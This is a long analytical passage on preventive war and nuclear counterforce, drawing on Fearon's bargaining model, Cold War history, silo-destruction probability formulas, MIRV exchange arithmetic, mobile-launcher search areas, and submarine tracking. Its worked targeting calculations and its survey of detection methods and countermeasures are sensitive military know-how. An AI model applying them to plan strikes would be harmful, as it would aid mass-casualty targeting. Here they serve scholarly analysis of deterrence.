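A shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first few years. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers reported to the Joint Chiefs on a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but would neither defeat the Soviet Union nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. By 1953 the United States had roughly ten times as many bombs as that plan required and had tested a hydrogen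 bomb, but it still did not attack.

The Soviet army remained an obstacle to an American attack for longer, because it would probably have occupied Western Europe in response. Stalin may have been counting on this when he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. More American bombs could shorten a Soviet advance but might not prevent it, and by the mid-1950s the Soviet Union could also destroy European cities from the air.

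Moral objections seem to have mattered, though they are hard to weigh because officials may write down respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Americans remembered Pearl Harbor as an infamous crime, and Robert Kennedy raised the comparison in 1962 when the president's advisers discussed a surprise air strike on Soviet missiles in Cuba. There were also political difficulties. A president would have had to go to war without asking Congress or else give up surprise, and many of the bombers needed bases in allied countries that did not want to become targets.

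Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do after winning, with everything from the river Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, starving and without a government. This objection did not depend on how many bombs the Soviets had, and a larger American arsenal strengthened it.

No single explanation covers the whole period. The shortage of bombs and the Soviet army are probably enough to explain American restraint until about 1951. For 1952 to 1954, when the American advantage was greatest, the political and moral objections and Eisenhower's doubts must explain more of it. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) cautions more generally that neither theorists nor historians have fully explained the important choices American leaders made about nuclear weapons.

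### When decline leads to war

Both sides usually lose something by fighting, so it is puzzling that a declining state would ever prefer war to a negotiated settlement. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains this as a commitment problem. Nobody can hold the rising state to a promise not to exploit its future strength, so the declining state may fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, it attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once the rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later.

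Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region. The declining state would win a war with probability *p₁* if it fought this year and *p₂* if it fought later, and the winner would take everything from then on. For this state, the damage from war is equivalent to losing *c* every year. The state values next year's benefits at *d* times this year's, where *d* is a discount factor below 1. War now is therefore worth (*p₁* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) to the declining state.

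If the state waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year its stronger rival will concede only enough to make war unattractive, which is worth (*p₂* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) at that point and *d* times as much today. Comparing the two options and rearranging shows that the declining state fights if

*p₁* − *d·p₂* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

With *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, if the chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in one year, the left side is 0.17 and the right side is 0.12, so the state fights. War is worth 6 to it, while waiting is worth at most 5.5. If the same fall takes ten years, at 0.01 a year, the left side is never more than 0.089, and there is no war. With these numbers, a state that starts at 0.8 will tolerate a fall of up to about 0.044 in a year.

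The slow decline is safe because it takes ten years. Ten small steps within a single year would be almost as dangerous as one large step. A slow decline can still lead to war if the state cares enough about the future. With *d* = 0.99, a fall of 0.01 a year is enough, since the left side is then 0.0179 and the right side 0.012. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) found more generally that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

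The formula makes the strong assumptions that both states know exactly how power will shift, that neither can stop it, and that they agree about who would win a war. It also assumes that neither state minds risk as such and that a war settles the matter permanently. Finally, it assumes that *p₂* is at least as large as *c*, since otherwise the declining state's later threat to fight would not be credible.

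Fearon's version also gives the rising state all the bargaining power. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) let the declining state make the offers instead, and war could still break out, but only if the coming shift in power was larger. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and the states are very patient, the declining state is sure to fight once its chance of winning is due to drop by more than 0.25. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the amount both sides save by not fighting.

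If *c* is greater than *p₁*, the declining state never fights, however fast its position worsens, because war would leave it worse off than giving up the entire prize. A rival with a secure second strike can impose such a cost, since no gain is likely to be worth the loss of the declining state's largest cities. Faster technological change could undo this by making power shift more quickly, or by exposing the rival's retaliatory forces and so reducing the expected cost of attacking.

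The period before a rival gains a second-strike capability may be the most dangerous. If the chance of winning stays at 0.8 while the cost of war rises next year from 0.2 to 1, then under Fearon's assumptions the declining state can expect a payoff of 6 from fighting now and at most 1 from waiting, so it should attack. The United States faced something like this in the early 1950s and did not attack. One reason may be that the danger to Europe already made the cost of war very high. Another is that the model exaggerates what the United States stood to lose in peacetime. The Soviet Union also feared nuclear war, so it could not simply dictate terms, and it did not take over Western Europe when its arsenal grew.

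The model also leaves out the greatest fear of many advocates of preventive war, which was that the Soviet Union would attack as soon as it was strong enough. That would be much worse than losing a share of influence, and someone who expected it might accept even a terrible war now. Eisenhower's 1953 memorandum fits a different mechanism described by Powell, in which a state fights because deterring its enemy for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

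### Building a second strike

In the early 1950s few people thought the American bomber force needed protection. The Air Force had asked RAND for advice on choosing overseas bases, and Wohlstetter and three colleagues turned the assignment into a study of whether the bombers would survive a Soviet attack. They began briefing officers on the results in 1953 and issued the full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, in 1954.

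The Air Force planned to move most of its medium-range bombers to bases in Europe, North Africa and elsewhere when war threatened. The team compared base systems by their distance from Soviet targets, from the best routes through Soviet defences, from supplies in the United States and from Soviet airfields. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight for both sides' bombers. The team calculated that a surprise attack with little more than a hundred bombs could destroy most of the aircraft on those bases. The Soviet Union was likely to have that many bombs by the middle of the decade.

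Keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them entirely in the air would have been safer but very expensive. The team recommended basing them in the United States and landing them overseas only briefly to refuel. Few bombers would then be at the overseas bases at any moment, and those at home would have more warning of an attack. The Air Force adopted much of this plan. The change was fairly cheap because it mostly affected where existing aircraft were based, and the Air Force could make it before the threat had fully developed.

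Missiles weakened the solution because they gave the home bases much less warning of attack. Wohlstetter therefore generalised the argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958. He complained that the shock of Sputnik had almost worn off and had only slightly increased bomber and missile production. He argued that a government had to keep working to preserve its ability to retaliate as the enemy's weapons improved, whereas most people in the debate assumed that two states with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically.

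He applied the lesson to the medium-range missiles that the United States was preparing to place in Europe. They were close enough to hit Soviet targets, but they stood in the open at a few known sites, where many kinds of Soviet aircraft and missiles could reach them with almost no warning. In a crisis, they would be useful mainly if fired first. The United States and its allies still deployed them in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

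By 1962 the United States had bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, missile submarines at sea and its first missiles in dispersed silos. The Soviet Union's few intercontinental missiles took hours to prepare, and its long-range bombers were concentrated at a small number of bases. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, helped to draft a plan for a limited surprise attack on these forces. The plan looked feasible on paper, but nobody could promise President Kennedy that it would destroy every Soviet weapon, and the survivors might have killed millions of Americans. That uncertainty was enough to deter an attack, even though the Soviet Union did not yet have a secure second strike in Wohlstetter's sense. This supports Brodie's view that a few surviving weapons can be enough to deter an attack, although the episode also shows that officials were willing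 to plan a first strike when one seemed possible.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have been more willing to attack rivals that did not yet have the bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities in such countries between 1941 and about 2012. In the Second World War the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

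Governments have also planned attacks they did not carry out. Kennedy considered using Taiwanese saboteurs or even small nuclear weapons against China's programme before its first test in 1964. India came close to bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, and the United States prepared for strikes on North Korea in 1994. China, Pakistan and North Korea all later acquired nuclear weapons, and no rival fought a preventive war to stop them.

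*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), a statistical study of cases from 1941 to 2000, found that attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans for them, were more likely when the two states had recently fought and when the state seeking the bomb was highly authoritarian. It found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Another team later obtained the same estimate for past conflict from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

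The feared consequences of attacking play a larger role in Fuhrmann's own case histories. American officials decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because they feared a larger war, and Indian officials worried about foreign condemnation. The two findings are compatible if such fears seldom outweigh an extreme threat but do decide some close cases. Many of the attacks also took place during existing wars, when the attacker had less to lose from escalation.

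Attacks on states that already had nuclear weapons are much rarer. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border conflict in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site in 1991 and missed. The commitment model would predict this pattern if even a small arsenal makes war much more damaging, though there are too few cases to be sure.

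Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that governments choose to start, rather than occurring on their own. If a rival can detect such a programme and credibly threaten to attack it, a government has good reason not to start one, and peace holds. The danger arises when the government can hide the work until the weapon is finished. A rival that knows this may attack on inconclusive evidence and sometimes hit a country that has no programme. Their example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

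The Soviet bomb fits only part of this argument. Stalin hid the details of his programme well enough for the test to surprise Washington, but American leaders knew that he wanted a bomb. They could not deter him because a threat of preventive war was not very believable when they had so few usable weapons and the Soviet army was so close to Western Europe. Uncertainty can also make governments wait. In the *Peaceful Uncertainty* model, states estimate future power from what they can observe now, and there are fewer wars than in models where states know future power in advance.

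Attacking a weapons programme can leave outsiders knowing less about it, which matters for any proposal to sabotage a rival's technology, including its AI projects. According to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, bombing a nuclear programme may drive it underground and give other countries a false sense of security. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on enriching uranium. Ten years later, some Iraqi nuclear facilities survived the American bombing because the United States did not know where they were, or that they existed.

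## Finding and destroying land-based missiles

An attacker can destroy only the nuclear missiles it can find, just as American bombers in Iraq could hit only the sites they knew about. Silos are easy to find, and guidance has improved so much since the 1970s that a silo alone no longer gives a missile much protection. Methods of finding missile trucks have also improved, but truck crews have cheap ways to stay hidden.

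### The odds against a silo

Two distances largely decide whether a warhead destroys a silo. The lethal radius (LR) is how close the warhead has to explode. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half of all warheads land. If misses scatter around that point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, one warhead destroys the silo with probability

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

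American silos of the early 1980s could withstand a shock wave of up to about 2,000 pounds per square inch, which a half-megaton explosion produces out to roughly 300 metres. A missile with a CEP of 300 metres, meaning that half its warheads land within that distance of the target, would therefore have a 50 per cent chance of destroying one. The destruction probability depends on the square of the ratio of lethal radius to CEP, so halving the CEP to 150 metres cuts the silo's chance of survival to one in sixteen and raises the attacker's chance of success to about 94 per cent. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power, so achieving the same improvement with a bigger bomb takes a warhead eight times as powerful.

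The formula leaves out missiles that fail in flight. If one in five fails, the 94 per cent falls to 75, and the attacker needs two warheads from different missiles to get back to 94. The formula also assumes that misses are random. American and Soviet crews had never fired their missiles over the North Pole, and errors in the gravity maps for that route might have pushed every warhead off target in the same direction, which firing more warheads would not have corrected.

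### Several warheads on one missile

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that could each send three warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union deployed similar missiles about five years later, and its largest, the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and two warheads aimed at a silo destroy it 94 per cent of the time. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 100 can attack only 50 silos. It destroys about 47 missiles and has none left, while its enemy has about 53. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to attack all 100 silos. It keeps 80 missiles with 800 warheads, and the enemy is left with about six missiles and 60 warheads.

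A country that fires first uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys its enemy's if each missile carries one warhead. But with ten warheads per missile, it can destroy far more missiles than it fires, which gives both countries a reason to strike first. Schelling's calculation that larger missile forces are harder to disarm assumed one warhead per missile, so it no longer held once missiles carried several.

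### The window of vulnerability

The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18s, and about 210 would have been enough to aim two warheads at each of the roughly 1,050 American silos. Paul Nitze, whose team had written NSC 68, warned in 1976 that this could give Soviet leaders a usable advantage. After losing its silos, the United States would still have had bombers and submarines, but the bombers were slow and the submarines' missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. An American president could have given in or attacked Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be next. Nitze and his allies called the coming years a "window of vulnerability".

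Their opponents replied that fallout from an attack on a thousand silos would kill millions of Americans, and that no Soviet leader could count on a president doing nothing afterwards.

The American government looked for a way to protect its new ten-warhead missile, the MX, from attack. President Carter planned to move 200 of them secretly among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. President Reagan cancelled that plan in 1981 and later proposed building 100 silos close together, but Congress refused to fund them. His proposal relied on fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next warhead to arrive.

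In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to settle the matter. In its report that April, the commission answered Nitze's argument by considering silos and bombers together. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases in under fifteen minutes, while missiles from Soviet territory took about thirty. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, warheads would explode on the bomber bases while the American silos were still intact, and the president could fire the missiles in them, certain that an attack was under way. If it timed all the warheads to land together, it would have to launch the land-based missiles first, which would give the bombers time to take off. American submarines at sea would survive in either case.

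The commission therefore recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, even though the silos were vulnerable. For the longer term, it wanted a small mobile missile with one warhead, which would be a poor target because an attacker would have to use more warheads than it destroyed. Congress funded only 50 MX missiles, and the government cancelled the small missile in 1992. By 2014, the United States had reduced its remaining silo missiles to one warhead each. By 1988, experts quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* did not see the vulnerability of American forces overall as a problem.

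American silos may never have been as exposed as Nitze feared. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet records to argue that American intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The formula is very sensitive to such a mistake. If an analyst thinks missiles miss by half as much as they really do, a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo will look like 94 per cent. Meanwhile, American missiles were becoming a threat to Soviet silos. According to the blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a secret American study in 1983 found that under generous assumptions the MX might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

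### Lieber and Press on accuracy

Missile accuracy kept improving after the Cold War. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that this had made disarming strikes plausible again, and that hardening, hiding and numbers all gave less protection than before.

For silos, they used unclassified models to estimate how often an attacking warhead would hit, miss or fail. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives a warhead from an American submarine about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If the warhead had stayed the same, that increase would have required the CEP to shrink to roughly a fifth of its 1985 value. Some submarine missiles now carry more powerful warheads, so guidance need not have improved by quite that much.

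They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos. If each warhead has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing one at each silo would leave about 20 missiles, and firing two would leave about two. Firing three would give the attacker about an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. That would take 600 warheads, roughly a third of those the United States keeps on its missiles and bombers, and a single fault shared by the warheads could still ruin the attack.

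Fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disrupts the next warhead, used to make it hard to aim several warheads at one silo. Lieber and Press think better accuracy removes this difficulty, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. About a quarter of the warheads on American land-based missiles in 1985 would have exploded too far away to destroy a silo but could still have disrupted the next warhead. If modern warheads either hit or fail in flight, a second is needed only when the first has not exploded and so cannot disrupt it.

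*Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze*, by the MIT physicist Postol (2017), describes a new fuze that makes American submarine warheads more effective against silos without better guidance. A warhead that is going to land too far beyond a silo passes over it on the way down, and the fuze makes it explode there, close enough to destroy the silo. Russia would have had trouble seeing this advance, because the Navy fitted the fuze inside existing warheads during a refurbishment.

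Greater accuracy could also reduce civilian deaths. Most fallout comes from explosions close enough to the ground for the fireball to draw in soil. A small warhead can explode above that height and still destroy a hardened target, provided it explodes almost directly overhead. Cutting explosive power from 300 kilotons to 0.3 shrinks the lethal radius tenfold, so the targeting error must shrink tenfold too. Lieber and Press fear that a strike with few civilian deaths would tempt a leader in a crisis far more than one that killed millions. The least powerful American weapon, at about 0.3 kilotons, is a bomb that an aircraft must carry to its target, so the temptation is more likely to arise with a handful of sites in North Korea than with hundreds of silos in Russia.

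### Replies to Lieber and Press

Some critics answered that nuclear weapons were unnecessary for such attacks because conventional ones had become accurate enough. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) responds that the largest American conventional bomb has the power of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest nuclear one. A conventional bomb therefore has to strike a hardened target directly, and jamming or bad weather could make it miss. Ludvik takes conventional weapons more seriously. Governments that considered attacking a small nuclear arsenal in past crises strongly preferred to use conventional weapons, so improving these might do more to make an attack thinkable than improving nuclear ones.

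Others denied that the United States wanted to disarm its rivals. Lieber and Press replied that it openly ran programmes for defeating enemy weapons of mass destruction, and argued that Russia and China would see little difference between these programmes and an effort to disarm them.

Critics have disputed the accuracy figures less than the conclusion. *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters, includes the objection that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Ludvik adds that no crisis between a small nuclear power and an enemy able to disarm it has ended in a disarming strike, which he attributes to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. That record covers few cases, but it fits the American restraint of the 1950s and early 1960s.

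The silo calculation also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. In 2006, Lieber and Press modelled an American strike on Russia and found that it could destroy the whole Russian arsenal, but only if it came as a surprise. Russia has long had the radars and procedures to launch on warning. Better accuracy therefore does more to make Russia fire quickly than to let the United States disarm it, which is a different danger.

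Lieber and Press concede that many countries could make their forces much safer given enough time and motivation. A submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo took 32 years to rise from 9 per cent to 90, which gave countries ample time to dig more silos or put missiles on trucks. If the same improvement took four years, a country that relied mainly on silos might have no quick response except planning to launch its missiles on warning of an attack.

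### How far a truck can go

A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could, after half an hour, be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is only about 140 square kilometres. It grows with the square of both time and speed, so doubling either quadruples it.

| Time since last sighting | Area at 40 km/h | Area at 80 km/h |
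|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 560 km² |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 5,030 km² |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 20,100 km² |

These are upper limits, because roads bend and heavy trucks cannot drive everywhere. Most unclassified studies assume the attacker bombards the whole area. If one nuclear warhead wrecks any truck within five kilometres, covering the smaller circle takes four warheads and covering the 1,260 square kilometres takes more than twenty. An attacker could have enough warheads to use four per launcher against a few dozen launchers, but probably not twenty.

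More frequent satellite passes shrink the area a mobile launcher could have reached since it was last seen, and software that finds the launcher in an image within seconds shrinks it further. American sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy noted that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training recognition software. He thinks AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

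Part of the delay is the missile's flight time, which faster recognition would not shorten. A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, and the launcher can keep driving until the warhead explodes. Even if a satellite spotted the launcher when the missile was fired, the launcher could be anywhere in the 1,260 square kilometres by the time the warhead arrived, unless it had stopped or the warhead could change course on the way. Missiles from submarines close to the enemy's coast could arrive in around ten minutes, though many Chinese and Russian launchers operate far inland.

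Software will also make mistakes, and ordinary trucks greatly outnumber launchers. If 100 launchers drive among 100,000 other heavy vehicles, a program that flags 99 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the other vehicles will pick out 99 launchers and about 1,000 false targets.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

The nearest thing to a wartime test came in the Gulf War, when Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from mobile launchers. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky and flew well over a thousand missions against the launchers. Pilots reported destroying about 80, but the Air Force's official survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. They may have hit decoys or ordinary trucks instead. Pilots saw a launcher or its launch on 42 occasions but could attack on only eight, because the crews drove off and hid within minutes of firing.

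The hunt did have some effect. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day for most of the remaining weeks. A similar reduction would be of little use to an attacker attempting a disarming nuclear strike, who has to destroy the launchers before they fire.

A nuclear attack would differ from the coalition's search in 1991. The attacker would not need to see the truck at the moment of bombing, since one warhead covers many square kilometres. But it would have no aircraft circling overhead, and Russia and China are much larger than the desert the coalition searched. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors than in 1991, and can send what they find to commanders much faster. Stanley (2006), a study for the US Air Force, found great technological progress but recommended persistent surveillance,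 better coordination and a permanent organisation for hunting launchers.

### MacDonald's model of satellite tracking

Radar satellites are suited to finding mobile launchers because they work at night and through cloud. But each radar mode has a limitation, and the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) attributes exaggerated estimates of what the satellites can do to these limitations. One mode detects only moving objects, so it loses a launcher that parks. Another can image stationary objects, but only over a small area at a time. To follow one truck, satellites have to switch between modes and hand the target on to each other as they pass out of range, without confusing it with another truck.

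In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations of how often each would detect a mobile missile launcher. He then calculated how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position and how many warheads it would take to cover the area where it might be. He found that tracking launchers well enough to attack them would require 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found countermeasures that were cheap or that the defender already had, and judged it unlikely that radar satellites would seriously threaten mobile missiles.

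Lalwani described some countermeasures to 80,000 Hours, drawing on a more recent paper by MacDonald. The defender can cover stretches of road with netting. Metal mesh with small enough gaps blocks radar, so an attacker tracking a truck by satellite cannot tell whether it has stopped, turned round or swapped places with another truck under the netting. The defender can also build decoys that look and move like launchers. If nine convincing decoys accompany each real launcher, the attacker has to follow and perhaps bombard ten times as many vehicles. Winter-Levy added that launchers could drive faster.

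A defender could put many of these measures in place before an attacker launched its satellites. The measures are so cheap that cutting the cost of satellites to a tenth of MacDonald's price might not change the result.

A defender could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. This is probably the least dependable of the measures. Sankaran (2019), in *Debating Space Security*, found that intercepting satellites is very difficult in realistic conditions, and that a country with China's capabilities could intercept few in a real battle. Large constellations also keep working after losing a few satellites. China has practised more since then, and in May 2026 a speaker at CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) described increasingly sophisticated close approaches by Chinese satellites. Even a successful attack would be risky, because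 the other side could take it for the start of a nuclear war.

*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, by the Chinese physicist Li, concludes that fairly simple countermeasures could defeat persistent tracking of China's DF-31 launchers by Space Radar, an American system that the government later cancelled. But Li did not think the launchers were guaranteed to survive, because the American arsenal was large enough to bombard a great deal of territory. He thought neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

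Launcher crews have to receive orders and report their positions, so an attacker who intercepted those messages could find launchers that netting hides from radar. The United States put great effort into finding Soviet mobile missiles late in the Cold War. Some scholars think public studies underestimate how well it did, but most of the evidence remains secret. MacDonald's conclusion is therefore strong for radar satellites alone but weaker when an attacker combines them with other sources of information.

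### Satellites and alert levels in 2025 and 2026

The United States has not announced a constellation that can follow missile trucks across Russia or China, but it is building systems that could contribute to one. In 2023 the Air Force retired its last E-8, an aircraft that used radar to track vehicles on the ground. The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, plan to track vehicles from orbit instead. By 2025 the Office had launched more than 200 satellites in about two years, most of them small. It has not disclosed how many carry radar or how well they can follow a vehicle, so it is unclear whether they meet MacDonald's requirement. The Finnish company Iceye had more than 50 radar satellites in orbit by then, but they take pictures of selected places and do not track anything continuously.

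The Pentagon also wants to track aircraft from space. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said in April 2026 that the system for doing this would probably be the most capable of its kind ever built, but would not do the entire job alone. In 2023, China put a radar satellite into a much higher orbit, from which it can watch a large part of Asia continuously. Its pictures are reportedly too coarse to identify a truck.

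Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when they raise their alert level. Pimpale points out that a launcher in its garrison is a fixed target, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise would not need to track it. Sending more launchers out on patrol would fix this within days, but it wears out trucks and crews and increases the risk of accidents, which is presumably why neither country does it all the time.

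China has moved towards higher readiness in another way. For decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's armed forces estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of its new silos, and that its warning satellites could detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and alert commanders two or three minutes later. That would allow China to launch on warning, as Russia already can. It is hard to say how much American surveillance of missile trucks contributed, because the accuracy of American warheads and American missile defences also gave China reasons to raise its readiness.

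In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), Manpreet Sethi expects AI-aided surveillance to push more countries towards high alert, because a government may fear for its launchers whether or not an enemy can find them. Sethi also thinks deterrence will mostly survive, since no attacker can rule out retaliation.

The most dangerous moment might come early in a crisis, when launchers leave their garrisons. The country sending them out would see this as a precaution, but its enemy might think they were preparing to fire. The launchers would also become harder to find with each hour, so an enemy considering an attack would want to strike before they had dispersed. Keeping some launchers on patrol at all times reduces this danger, because the enemy then has less to gain from attacking quickly.

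## Finding missile submarines

The United States keeps a larger share of its long-range nuclear warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and a submarine on patrol is much harder to find than a missile on a truck. But new sensors might make missile submarines easier to find again, as many Soviet ones were during the Cold War, when the US Navy followed them.

### Why submarines are hard to find

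Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves almost at the surface. Light goes further, but little of it gets below 200 metres even in very clear water. Low-pitched sound can travel thousands of kilometres. It bends towards the depth where it moves slowest, often about a kilometre down, which stops it from spreading up and down. The same bending can steer sound away from a nearby listener.

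Navies search for submarines with passive and active sonar. Passive sonar listens with underwater microphones and does not reveal the searcher, but a single reading gives only the direction of a sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which also gives the distance. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, so the submarine has time to leave.

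Sound that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of distance, so if a submarine's sound power is cut to a hundredth, a listener has to be ten times closer to detect it. Engineers make submarines quieter mainly by isolating the machinery from the hull and improving the propeller.

Submarines are also harder to detect when they move slowly. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of American and Japanese listening equipment in the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. The study estimated that a long line of microphones on the seabed could detect a fast submarine 50 to 90 kilometres away and a slow one 5 to 63 kilometres away. A shorter line towed behind a ship could detect the slow submarine only within about six kilometres.

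The estimates vary so much partly because conditions at sea vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ a hundredfold between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia, growing ship traffic has recently increased noise about tenfold per decade. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

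### How the US Navy trailed Soviet submarines

In the 1950s the United States began laying microphones on the seabed and connecting them by cable to stations on shore, in a network called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). Early Soviet missile submarines were noisy and carried short-range missiles. *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013) cites a Russian history in noting that the submarines spent a long time travelling to their patrol areas, which gave the network many chances to detect them.

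Spy satellites and Norwegian intelligence often gave warning that a submarine was about to leave port. SOSUS then gave its rough position, and an American attack submarine, armed with torpedoes rather than long-range nuclear missiles, followed it using passive sonar. According to *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, these operations were so sensitive that even top-secret Navy documents did not mention them until the late 1970s. In March 1978 USS *Batfish* intercepted a Soviet missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea and followed it for more than six weeks.

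In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argued that such successes made second-strike forces far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. Besides SOSUS, they described ships that towed long lines of microphones, and efforts by the Navy and the National Security Agency to collect Soviet signals. Even a quiet submarine could give away its position by using its radio.

Their evidence that the United States tracked individual submarines is strong, but it is less clear that the Navy could have sunk them all in time. The political scientist Andrew Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired the article but expected critics to object that it often relied on words such as "likely" and "could have". *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015) goes further, claiming that American submarines had nearly every Yankee-class boat, the main Soviet type from the late 1960s,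 in their line of fire when it came within range of the United States. The Navy has released too few records for outsiders to check that claim.

Even if the Americans had trailed a submarine successfully, they might not have stopped all its missiles. *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* describes plans to attack a Soviet submarine when it launched its first missile or, in some proposals, when the Americans heard its missile hatches open. A submarine with 16 missiles might have fired several before a torpedo hit it. Most Soviet warheads were on land, so sinking the submarines would have removed only part of the country's ability to retaliate.

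### The Soviet answer

Before the Soviet Union could build quiet submarines, it used longer-range missiles to avoid the long journeys. In 1972 it sent the first Delta-class submarine to sea with a missile that could fly 4,210 nautical miles, about 7,800 kilometres. The Delta could hit the United States from waters near the Soviet coast, where Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect it. Strategists call these waters bastions. Soviet designers had begun work on the missile in the 1960s, so it was probably not just a response to American trailing.

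Soviet missile submarines were still in danger after they moved to the bastions. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said that American submarines would attack them "in the first five minutes of the war", and the strategy the Navy published in 1986 included attacks inside the bastions. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later recalled that the Navy had known exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were, whether in port or at sea.

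Quieter submarines did the most to close the gap. According to *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), the American advantage remained largely intact until the mid-1980s, when the Soviet Union deployed its first truly quiet nuclear submarines. The Soviet Union had begun moving its patrols nearer home about five years after the first Yankee entered service, but took nearly twenty years to build quiet submarines.

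Making submarines quieter was also expensive, unlike hanging netting over roads to hide trucks. The Delta IV of the 1980s was about a third as noisy as the Delta III, but it was 39 feet longer and displaced 1,200 tons more. *SOSUS Contribution to the Economic Collapse of the Soviet Union*, published by IUSSCAA, an association of people who had worked on the American listening network, calls the cost of such measures economically crippling. That seems exaggerated, since submarines accounted for only part of Soviet military spending.

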